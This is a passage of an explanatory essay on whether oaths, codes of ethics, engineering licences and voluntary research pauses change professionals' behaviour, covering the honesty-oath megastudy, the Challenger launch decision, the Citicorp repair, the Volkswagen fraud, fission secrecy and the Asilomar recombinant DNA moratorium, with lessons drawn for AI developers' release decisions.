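The banker's oath has a fixed text, so the Dutch experiment could not compare different wordings. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, compared 21 oaths in one study of 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers made 98 suggestions and voted on which to test. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025, journal version).

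Participants earned money in a short sorting task and then reported how much they had earned. The experimenters deducted 35% of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned £2 but reported £1 would pay 35p instead of 70p. Everyone except a control group committed to one of the oaths, either by ticking a box or by retyping the words. Some did this before the sorting task and others just before they reported their income.

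The main measure was tax compliance, the share of their true income that people reported. A selection of the results shows how much the wording mattered:

| Wording of the oath | Average tax compliance | Participants who reported dishonestly | Share of tax lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| To earn the trust of fellow citizens, I will be honest | 82.7% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
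| I swear upon my honour to be honest in this study | 84.5% | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| I will be honest in this study | 85.0% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| I understand that misreporting is forbidden, and I will be honest | 89.4% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| I will be honest when reporting my income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | 11.6% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved compliance, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective one differed from the plain promise in the fourth row only by naming the act in which people might cheat. It cut the share of tax lost by almost half compared with no oath. Swearing on one's honour did no better than the plain promise, and a promise to earn the trust of fellow citizens had almost no effect. An oath that ChatGPT wrote, full of phrases about integrity and a just society, reached 87.0% compliance.

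These results favour plain, precise promises over solemn ones. They suggest that people who promise to be honest in general can still find reasons why the case at hand does not count, and that this is harder when the promise names the case. The second-best oath may have worked differently. It told people that misreporting was forbidden, so some may have been obeying a rule rather than keeping a promise.

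The effects were still small. Even under the best oath, more than one participant in six reported dishonestly. Taken together, the 21 oaths raised honesty by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The best-performing oath probably also benefited from some luck. After correcting for this, Zickfeld and colleagues estimated its effect at 0.17 standard deviations.

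Earlier research had looked more promising. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a review that pooled 124 measured effects of honesty oaths, pledges and honour codes and found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations. But researchers are more likely to publish experiments that succeed, and one correction for this lowered the figure to 0.14. Studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud outside the laboratory had found mixed effects or none.

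Whether people ticked a box or retyped the oath made little difference. Committing just before the report worked slightly better than committing before the sorting task, but the advantage was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. The two moments were only minutes apart, whereas a bank employee may go years between taking the oath and facing the choice it was meant to govern.

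### The retracted finding about signing first

The best-known claim about the timing of honesty pledges rested on fabricated data. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included mileage reports from a car insurer's customers, who had each received one of the two forms. Those who signed at the top supposedly reported about 2,400 more miles per car, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums. The result was appealing because moving a signature line costs an insurer or a tax office almost nothing.

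In 2020 the original authors and two new colleagues, Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, published further experiments in which signing first made no difference. The following year the researchers behind the blog Data Colada examined the insurance records and found patterns that real drivers could not have produced. Roughly equal numbers of cars had covered every distance up to 50,000 miles, and none had gone further, whereas real mileages cluster around a typical value and a few people drive far more. The journal retracted the original paper in September 2021.

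The retracted paper's main claim was about where to sign, and most of the evidence on whether pledges work comes from other studies, so the retraction does not undermine honesty pledges as such. It does mean that an organisation cannot expect to make people honest merely by moving the signature. Two of the retracted paper's five authors also contributed to the megastudy, but another researcher, Janis Zickfeld, ran it and analysed the data.

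### A code of ethics for software developers

Software developers do the work most like that of AI developers among the people in these experiments. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest association of computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions among 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

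Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other half that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The dilemmas covered topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and taking an employer's files home. Many came from questions developers had posted on an online forum.

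The code made no significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. In one dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions fraud, participants had to say whether they would write software to evade a test. Among the professionals, who were experienced developers, 21 of the 49 who had the code said they would, as did 21 of the 56 who did not have it, or two in five overall.

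This is weak evidence that codes do nothing. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody risked a job by refusing or gained a bonus by going along. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, which made the two groups more alike. The researchers tracked whether students opened the page with the code, but not whether the professionals did.

The groups were also too small. With 49 people in one and 56 in the other, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more in a single choice. Mentioning the oath to Dutch advisers had an effect of 16 points, and the best online oath raised average compliance by about 7 points. The researchers would probably have missed an effect of either size from the ACM code. McNamara and colleagues list earlier research on codes of ethics in which six studies found fewer unethical decisions when people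 had a code and two found no effect.

The students' answers did differ according to whether they recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the dilemma. None of the 19 who recognised it would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known cases than from a list of principles. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. A teacher could test the idea by telling half of a class about the case before giving everyone the questionnaire.

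### Having a code and enforcing it

A company's code usually comes with training, managers who take it more or less seriously, and some chance of punishment. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled three decades of research on unethical decisions at work and separated the existence of a code from its enforcement. Having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but such choices were less common where employees saw that their employer enforced it.

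Much of this research consists of surveys, so the link may not be causal. A company that enforces its code may also hire more carefully or set less demanding sales targets. Employees who behave badly may also be more likely to notice that nobody enforces the rules. But the result agrees with what happened in North Carolina, where doctors stopped helping with executions only after the medical board threatened their licences.

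The Dutch banking case is harder to interpret, because nearly half of the advisers in the control group still favoured the loan despite both an oath and real enforcement. One explanation is that the enforcement was aimed at other conduct. If an adviser looks up a neighbour's account, the bank can find a record of it and the committee can punish the adviser, whereas poor advice about a car loan leaves little evidence and earns money for the bank that would have to report it.

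### From individual choices to team decisions

Each person in these experiments made a choice alone, with a few pounds or one customer's loan at stake. Most important decisions in a company involve many people. Loonen and Rutgers cite the argument that a banking service results from a complex process inside the bank, and that it may be wrong to hold a single employee responsible for it. Releasing an AI model also involves many people. One engineer designs the safety tests, another runs them against a deadline, a manager summarises the results and an executive approves the release. Each could keep a promise to be honest and careful, and the company could still release a model that nobody has tested properly.

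In the Dutch study, a single question from a disguised customer changed some advisers' behaviour. Colleagues can ask the same kind of question, so a team can make a promise easier to keep. But colleagues usually have the same deadline and the same reasons to avoid the subject.

The online results suggest having a named person make a specific promise. An executive might promise not to approve a release before reading the full test results. Breaking that promise would be harder to explain away than breaking a promise to act responsibly. None of these experiments tested such a promise on a team, or on anyone who stood to lose a market to a rival by keeping it.

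It is also difficult to discipline people for shared decisions. In the Dutch signature affair, 76 employees received bans. Herregodts and colleagues report that the foundation's director also investigated managers, but dropped the cases in five decisions of March 2020 because the managers had not been personally involved enough. The director has closed other cases because the investigation could not establish which of several people was to blame.

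The committee has occasionally dealt with decisions near the top of a bank. In 2022 it ruled on three linked complaints that bankers had failed to weigh the ethics of a pay proposal for their chief executive. But the same year, members of the Dutch parliament asked why the disciplinary body could not judge whether the former leaders of ING, one of the country's largest banks, had broken their oath. The body had said this was because of its limited powers. In its reply, published on its official site Officiële bekendmakingen, the government stressed that investigators need access to the relevant documents.

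## Engineers, licences and the power to refuse

Canadian engineers have a ceremony that grew out of the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, which killed 76 people during construction. The Corporation of the Seven Wardens, in *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*, blames the collapse on design flaws, inadequate oversight and arrogance. Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer and professor, worked for laws to regulate the profession, but he also wanted graduates to make a promise in front of older engineers. He asked Rudyard Kipling to write it, and six engineers took the first "Obligation" in Montreal in April 1925. More than half a million have taken it since.

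In the Obligation, which Kipling wrote, the engineer pledges not to pass bad workmanship or faulty material, and asks pardon in advance for failures, trusting that the memory of the promise will return in moments of weakness. Each participant receives a rough iron or steel ring to wear on the little finger of the working hand. Engineers Geoscientists Manitoba's *Iron Ring Ceremony* calls it a myth that the first rings came from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge. The same page describes the Obligation as a solemn expression of intent rather than an oath, although it serves the same purpose as one.

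The ring is a sensible way to renew a reminder that might otherwise fade. The effect of the oath shown to the Munich medical students may have worn off within minutes, but an engineer sees the ring at every working meeting. No one knows whether it changes any designs. It also gives its wearer no authority, since the right to practise comes from a separate licence.

Engineers' codes of ethics go further than Kipling's text in saying whose interests come first. The American Society of Civil Engineers' code opens with the rule that "Engineers shall hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" (ASCE, 2007). Unlike a physician, whose first duty is to the patient, an engineer has a first duty to the strangers who will cross the bridge, and this duty can conflict with the wishes of the client paying for it.

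### What a seal does

Licensed engineers have a power that no oath gives them. In the United States and Canada, a licensed engineer must sign and seal the plans for most large buildings and bridges before the authorities allow construction. If the engineer thinks the design is unsafe and refuses, the project stops. An engineer who seals a dangerous design can lose their licence.

If an engineer refuses to seal a design, the client can look for a more obliging one, but that engineer would be risking a licence too. The penalty for giving in applies to everyone the client could lawfully hire, so an engineer who refuses loses less business than if competitors could safely say yes. This makes the engineer's position different from that of a physicist who unilaterally refuses to design a warhead.

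The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed American engineers, wants every decision chain to include someone who has the necessary expertise and a duty to put safety above everything else. Most of American industry is not legally required to have such a person. Fifty-three US states and territories have some form of licensing exemption, according to NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions*. The industrial exemption typically allows employees of manufacturers and utilities to do engineering work without a licence. A carmaker's employee can therefore design brakes without the licence that someone designing a footbridge for a town may need. The usual justification is that manufacturers can already be sued over their products.

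In August 2011 the state licensing boards voted 60 to 5 to extend their model law to products, machines and processes that affect public safety, according to an NSPE article that lacajun reposted in *NCEES*, a thread on an engineers' forum. A model law has no force until a legislature adopts it. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) still called for the states to abolish the exemptions. An article in Machine Design lists the engineering community among three forces that support the exemption laws.

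### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger was due to lift off from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol had built its two booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. The afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. The coldest launch so far had been a year earlier, with the seals at 53°F (12°C). When the engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters from that launch, he found grease blackened by gas that had blown past the first of the two seals in a joint.

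That evening the engineers put their case to NASA managers by telephone. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from most of the participants. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, and they were forecast to be at about 29°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, supported him. George Hardy of NASA said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by maintaining its recommendation.

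The engineers' evidence was suggestive at best. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and four test motors fired with their seals at 47 to 52°F had not leaked, though workers had packed the putty in their joints more carefully. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, called the data inconclusive and objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted thirty.

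In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that the general manager, Jerry Mason, began by saying they had to make a management decision. One engineer sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but neither got an answer. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four senior executives voted without the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

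Mason testified that the managers had also considered tests in which O-rings with large pieces cut out of them still sealed. Boisjoly thought these tests were irrelevant because he feared that cold rings would not move into place in time. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

Lund also explained that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. When data are ambiguous, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. The same could happen at an AI developer's checkpoint if nobody has decided beforehand whether to stop or continue after an unclear test result.

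The power to refuse that night belonged to the company. NASA's procedures required contractors to certify in writing that their hardware was fit to fly, and NASA asked Thiokol for a signed copy of the new recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later said that he had refused to sign it. Kilminster signed instead, as he normally did. A required signature gives an objector little power when the employer can choose who signs. Boisjoly told the commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing from an engineer.

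Boisjoly's serious trouble began after the accident, when he gave the commission his memos and contradicted his managers' testimony. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he writes that a company president scolded him for airing dirty laundry and kept him away from NASA while Thiokol redesigned the joint. Thiokol restored his position on paper after pressure from angry senators. He stopped work in July 1986, went on extended sick leave and then received disability pay of 60% of his salary. He writes that some colleagues who had stayed silent were promoted. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave him a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility, according to Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*.

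### The Citicorp Center repair

Teachers of engineering ethics often pair Boisjoly with William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the 59-storey Citicorp Center in Manhattan. The tower stands on four columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. In June 1978, a year after the tower was finished, a student's questions about the columns prompted LeMessurier to recheck how it would behave in winds that strike a corner. The building code required a calculation only for winds that hit a side squarely.

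*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) reports that LeMessurier found corner winds raised the strain in some of the diagonal braces by 40%. The load on the bolts joining those braces rose much more, because the bolts carry only the part of the wind's pull that the building's weight does not cancel. For example, if the pull is 100 units and the weight cancels 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull grows to 140, the weight still cancels only 75, so the bolts carry 65, which is 160% more. LeMessurier had specified welded joints, which would have been strong enough, but his New York office had accepted the steel company's proposal to use bolts.

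LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint, and so bring down the tower, would come about once every 16 years. A 410-ton block at the top damped the building's swaying and reduced the risk to once in 55 years, but it needed electricity, which could fail in a storm. He expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace if he spoke up, but within days he had told the insurers' lawyers, the architect and the bank. Welders then strengthened the joints. In MIT's *The Right Stuff* he said that, in return for a licence and respect, an engineer is "supposed to be self-sacrificing".

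LeMessurier's position was much stronger than Boisjoly's. He ran his own firm, so no manager could overrule him, and his client badly wanted to keep a new $175 million headquarters standing, whereas Thiokol's customer wanted to launch. His licence may have mattered to him, but so may ordinary conscience, and the threat of professional ruin was also a reason to keep quiet. Engineers can only withhold their seal over a danger they have noticed, and qualified engineers had approved this design without noticing the problem.

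LeMessurier was also far less open with the public than with the bank. Kremer, in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case*, points out that Citicorp told the press the building was in no danger, and that LeMessurier knew this was false and helped supply the cover story. Officials drew up plans to evacuate 156 city blocks without telling the people who lived and worked there. NSPE's ethics board later considered a nearly identical scenario and rejected withholding such information from thousands of people at risk. Two senior members of LeMessurier's firm dispute his account. They say the firm considered corner winds early in the design, and one says he discussed the change to bolts with LeMessurier at the time. Duthinh (2019), in *Blown Away*, asks whether the repairs were necessary.

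### The Volkswagen emissions fraud

At Volkswagen, engineers objected to a fraud and then took part in it. In 2006 they were developing a diesel engine that could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides as well as the company's other design goals. They used software that recognised official tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017, engineers raised objections in the autumn of 2006 and took them to a senior manager, who told them to go ahead and not to get caught.

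The objectors did not go to the authorities, and the company sold more than half a million of the cars in the United States. Independent researchers exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. An employee finally defied instructions and told Californian officials about the software in August 2015, when regulators were already pressing for an explanation. An American court later sentenced one of the engineers, James Liang, to 40 months in prison.

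No licensed engineer had to seal the engine software. If one had, that engineer might have sided with the objectors and blocked it, or the company might have found someone willing to seal it. The fraud was already a crime, and the prospect of prison did not deter the people involved, presumably because they expected the software to stay hidden. The threat of losing a licence might not have deterred them either. A few lines among millions in a car's software are much easier to conceal than an unsafe beam, which is visible on a drawing that an outside inspector can check.

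### Evidence without a comparison group

These cases have no comparison group, so nobody can know whether the Challenger launch would have gone differently with a licensed engineer in Kilminster's place. They are also famous because they ended in disaster or came close to it. Newspapers don't report it when an engineer refuses to seal a bad design and the client fixes it. NSPE concedes that it is impossible to know how many failures licensing has prevented. The exemptions differ between states, so a researcher could in principle compare accident rates, but a faulty product designed in one state may fail in another.

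The Challenger case alone is enough to show that a company won't always heed its experts, even when they are competent, unanimous and willing to speak. Between 10.30 and 11 pm, Thiokol reversed its recommendation after executives excluded the engineers from the decision, although the forecast had not changed and nobody had run a new test. This is good evidence that it matters who has the final say, but weaker evidence that a licensed engineer would have held out, since Lund, the company's most senior engineer, changed his mind under pressure.

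Hardy's statement that he would not overrule the contractor is particularly useful because he made it before the accident. The launch director also testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation, but by then he knew how the flight had ended.

### The American attempt to license software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. At first they could qualify on experience alone. After 2006 they had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering, because software engineering had no exam of its own. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the Texas licensing board and two organisations of electrical and computer engineers campaigned for one. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards backed the idea in writing. The National Council of Examiners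 for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered the exam in 2013.

Only 81 candidates took the software engineering PE exam in its first five years, according to NCEES. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES discontinued the software engineering exam after the April 2019 sitting.

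Tim Miller, who ran the council's examinations, said it was hard to persuade people to take the test when state boards were not regulating the work. A software engineer at a technology company could write code for a lifetime without a licence, so the examination took time and money and did little for an engineer's career. Its failure shows that employers and engineers will mostly ignore a licence the law does not require, but it shows little about whether compulsory licensing would make software safer. Anyone who wants to license AI engineers would face the same problem. Few developers would have a reason to earn a licence, or to fear losing it, unless it were required for some task companies cannot do without, such as approving the release of a model.

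## Scientists who paused their own research: nuclear fission and recombinant DNA

Planning an experiment doesn't require an engineer's licence, so a research scientist can't stop one by withholding a seal. Scientists who wanted to stop dangerous work in their field have had to persuade their rivals to stop too. In 1939 physicists asked colleagues only to keep discoveries about nuclear fission out of the journals while the experiments continued, and at first they failed. In 1974 molecular biologists asked each other to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows their colleagues did.

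### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, when he realised that a chain reaction was possible if each neutron that struck an atom released two more. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he suggested in 1935 sharing results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

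The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 made the idea much more plausible. It now depended on whether a splitting nucleus gives off neutrons, and how many. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nothing should be published if uranium did emit neutrons. By Weart's account, however, Szilard wrote only that it might be necessary to prevent publication and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and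 in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr accepted it despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

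Joliot replied that he would publish. He believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributed the refusal to the earlier publication of one letter. The French did complain that an American group's results had already reached the press, but their other reasons were probably enough for them to refuse.

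On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and both Germany and Britain began official research.

### Secrecy after the war began

American journals kept publishing fission research after war broke out in Europe that September. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but he did so after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked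 him to.

German physicists later made their own measurements of carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication could have exposed the German mistake, but Germany put far fewer resources into its project than the United States did, and a reactor is only one step towards a bomb.

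The gap in American secrecy closed after June 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without seeing its connection to fission research. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee held back the sensitive ones and promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the physicists' public spirit. Within weeks, physicists had censored their whole field without government involvement, while the United States was still at peace.

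The lack of new papers on fission was itself a clue to the American bomb project. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in an American journal that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, describes the paper as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In early 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the Soviet air force, looked for responses in journals at a university library. He found none and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. Soviet spies had already sent better evidence, so Flerov's letter may not have been decisive.

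### The Franck Report and Rotblat's departure

Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who later advocated a scientists' oath, asked to leave Los Alamos when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its effort. He is usually described as the only scientist who left for moral reasons. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

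Rotblat had also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could hardly encourage them to follow. The scientists had not agreed beforehand to stop if Germany gave up, so when the original reason for the work disappeared, nobody had to decide whether to continue.

In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report. It argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of scientific advisers that included Fermi replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

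Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. According to the Nuclear Museum, it never gained much support outside Chicago and Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites. General Leslie Groves, the project's military director, tried to keep it from reaching Truman. Physicists in 1939 could still decide among themselves what to publish, but by 1945 they could only advise a government that already had the material for a bomb.

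### The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the resulting bacteria might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

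Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to combine DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria. The method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. Worried colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called on scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

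- giving bacteria new genes for resistance to antibiotics or for making toxins, including new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other hosts.

They advised caution, but not a halt, for experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines, and proposed holding an international meeting early the following year. They acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had as much to gain as anyone from moving ahead quickly.

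Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace (2015) reaches the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference* and adds that the committee had kept its list short partly so that others would accept it. No breach has come to light, but nobody inspected laboratories, so some breaches may have gone unnoticed.

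In particular, this evidence does not cover secret laboratories. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation to the 1975 meeting were involved in their country's new secret biological weapons programme. Western biologists had no way to check whether that programme ran any of the experiments on Berg's list during the halt.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

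In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, together with lawyers and 16 journalists. On the last evening a law professor explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt someone. Grace reports that the talk frightened many attendees. The next day a large majority voted to resume research under safety rules and to keep deferring a few of the most dangerous experiments. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the recommendations, as did Cohen.

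The NIH issued guidelines in July 1976 that required stricter precautions for riskier work. The lowest level of physical containment was standard laboratory practice, while the highest involved airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which no more than one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Companies did not have to follow them but generally did.

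Scientists went on to perform hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. The lack of harm was fortunate, because later tests showed that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed and could live on nutrients from broken-up wild bacteria. Without evidence of harm, the biologists never faced the harder choice of whether to extend their halt for years.

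### Who decided, and in whose interest

The organisers of Asilomar kept some questions off the agenda. At the opening session, one of them, David Baltimore, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that the organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and control over research, but did not. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that the organisers had to exclude such questions because the meeting's purpose was to support a system of voluntary controls under the NIH.

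Some participants openly wanted to avoid legislation. Grace quotes a 1976 letter in which Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Boyer later said he had found the attempt at self-regulation self-serving. He was not a disinterested critic, since Stanford had applied for a patent on his and Cohen's technique in November 1974, four months into the moratorium. Berg learned of the patent application before the meeting and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Cobb thinks the whole effort would have looked like a way to get rich quick if the news had come out.

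Berg (2004) replies in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had raised the alarm about their own work when they had every incentive to keep quiet. Journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants at Asilomar and were free to criticise what they heard. Berg writes that the organisers set aside other uses of the technology because those uses were still far in the future, while the risky experiments were ready to begin.

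This is a good answer to the charge of a cover-up, but it doesn't settle who should have decided. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous, a bias outsiders would not have had. Even Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if his own work had been at stake.

Involving the public would not necessarily have ended the research either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, banned recombinant DNA work for three months and later extended the ban to six. Biologists set up counters in the street to talk to residents, as one recalls in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. A review board of mostly non-scientists then recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards.

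### Why the biologists' halt held

The fission and recombinant DNA cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they can rule out some simple explanations, such as the number of laboratories. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* cites the astronomer Martin Rees's view that the small size of the recombinant DNA field made agreement easier. But in 1939 only the groups in New York and Paris were doing the crucial fission experiment, and a single refusal was still enough to ruin the plan.

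A common funder probably helped the biologists pause their research, since anyone who defied Berg's letter had reason to worry about their next NIH grant. But the NIH had no guidelines during the moratorium, and its grants cannot explain why foreign laboratories complied. NIH funding better explains why scientists obeyed the later guidelines. The physicists had no common funder. Szilard paid for his experiments with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, while Joliot had to win support in France.

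Both cases involved commercial hopes, but these conflicted with the agreement only in the fission case. The French scientists feared that withholding their results would cost them funding for nuclear power. Stanford's patent covered work that Cohen and Boyer had already done, so they could comply with the halt and still profit.

The conflict grew once laboratories were racing to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California put the rat insulin gene into bacteria not certified for such work (*DNA Violations*, 1977). They said they had destroyed the material when they realised their error, and they repeated the experiment with certified bacteria.

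Whether war makes scientists more willing to hold back depends on what they are asked to give up. The threat of war did not persuade Joliot to stop publishing in April 1939, but the fall of France helped persuade American physicists to accept censorship in 1940. By then secrecy gave their own side an advantage, but stopping the experiments would have given it to Germany, and the physicists who stopped publishing went on to build a bomb. The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 did not think they were in a race with a military enemy.

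The recombinant DNA researchers also had a rough end date. Berg's committee promised a meeting within months, whereas Weisskopf had proposed delaying publication until it was certain to do no harm, which could have meant forever. The DNA researchers therefore faced only a limited delay at first, but some waited longer than they expected, and Watson later recalled a delay of a couple of years.

Scientists may break a pause even when others can easily find out. Anyone who opened *Nature* could see that Joliot had published, but nobody could punish him, and publication brought him credit. A biologist in 1974 could have run a forbidden experiment unnoticed, but could have gotten credit for it only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. This deterrent is much weaker for a secret weapons laboratory or a company, which can benefit from results without publishing them.

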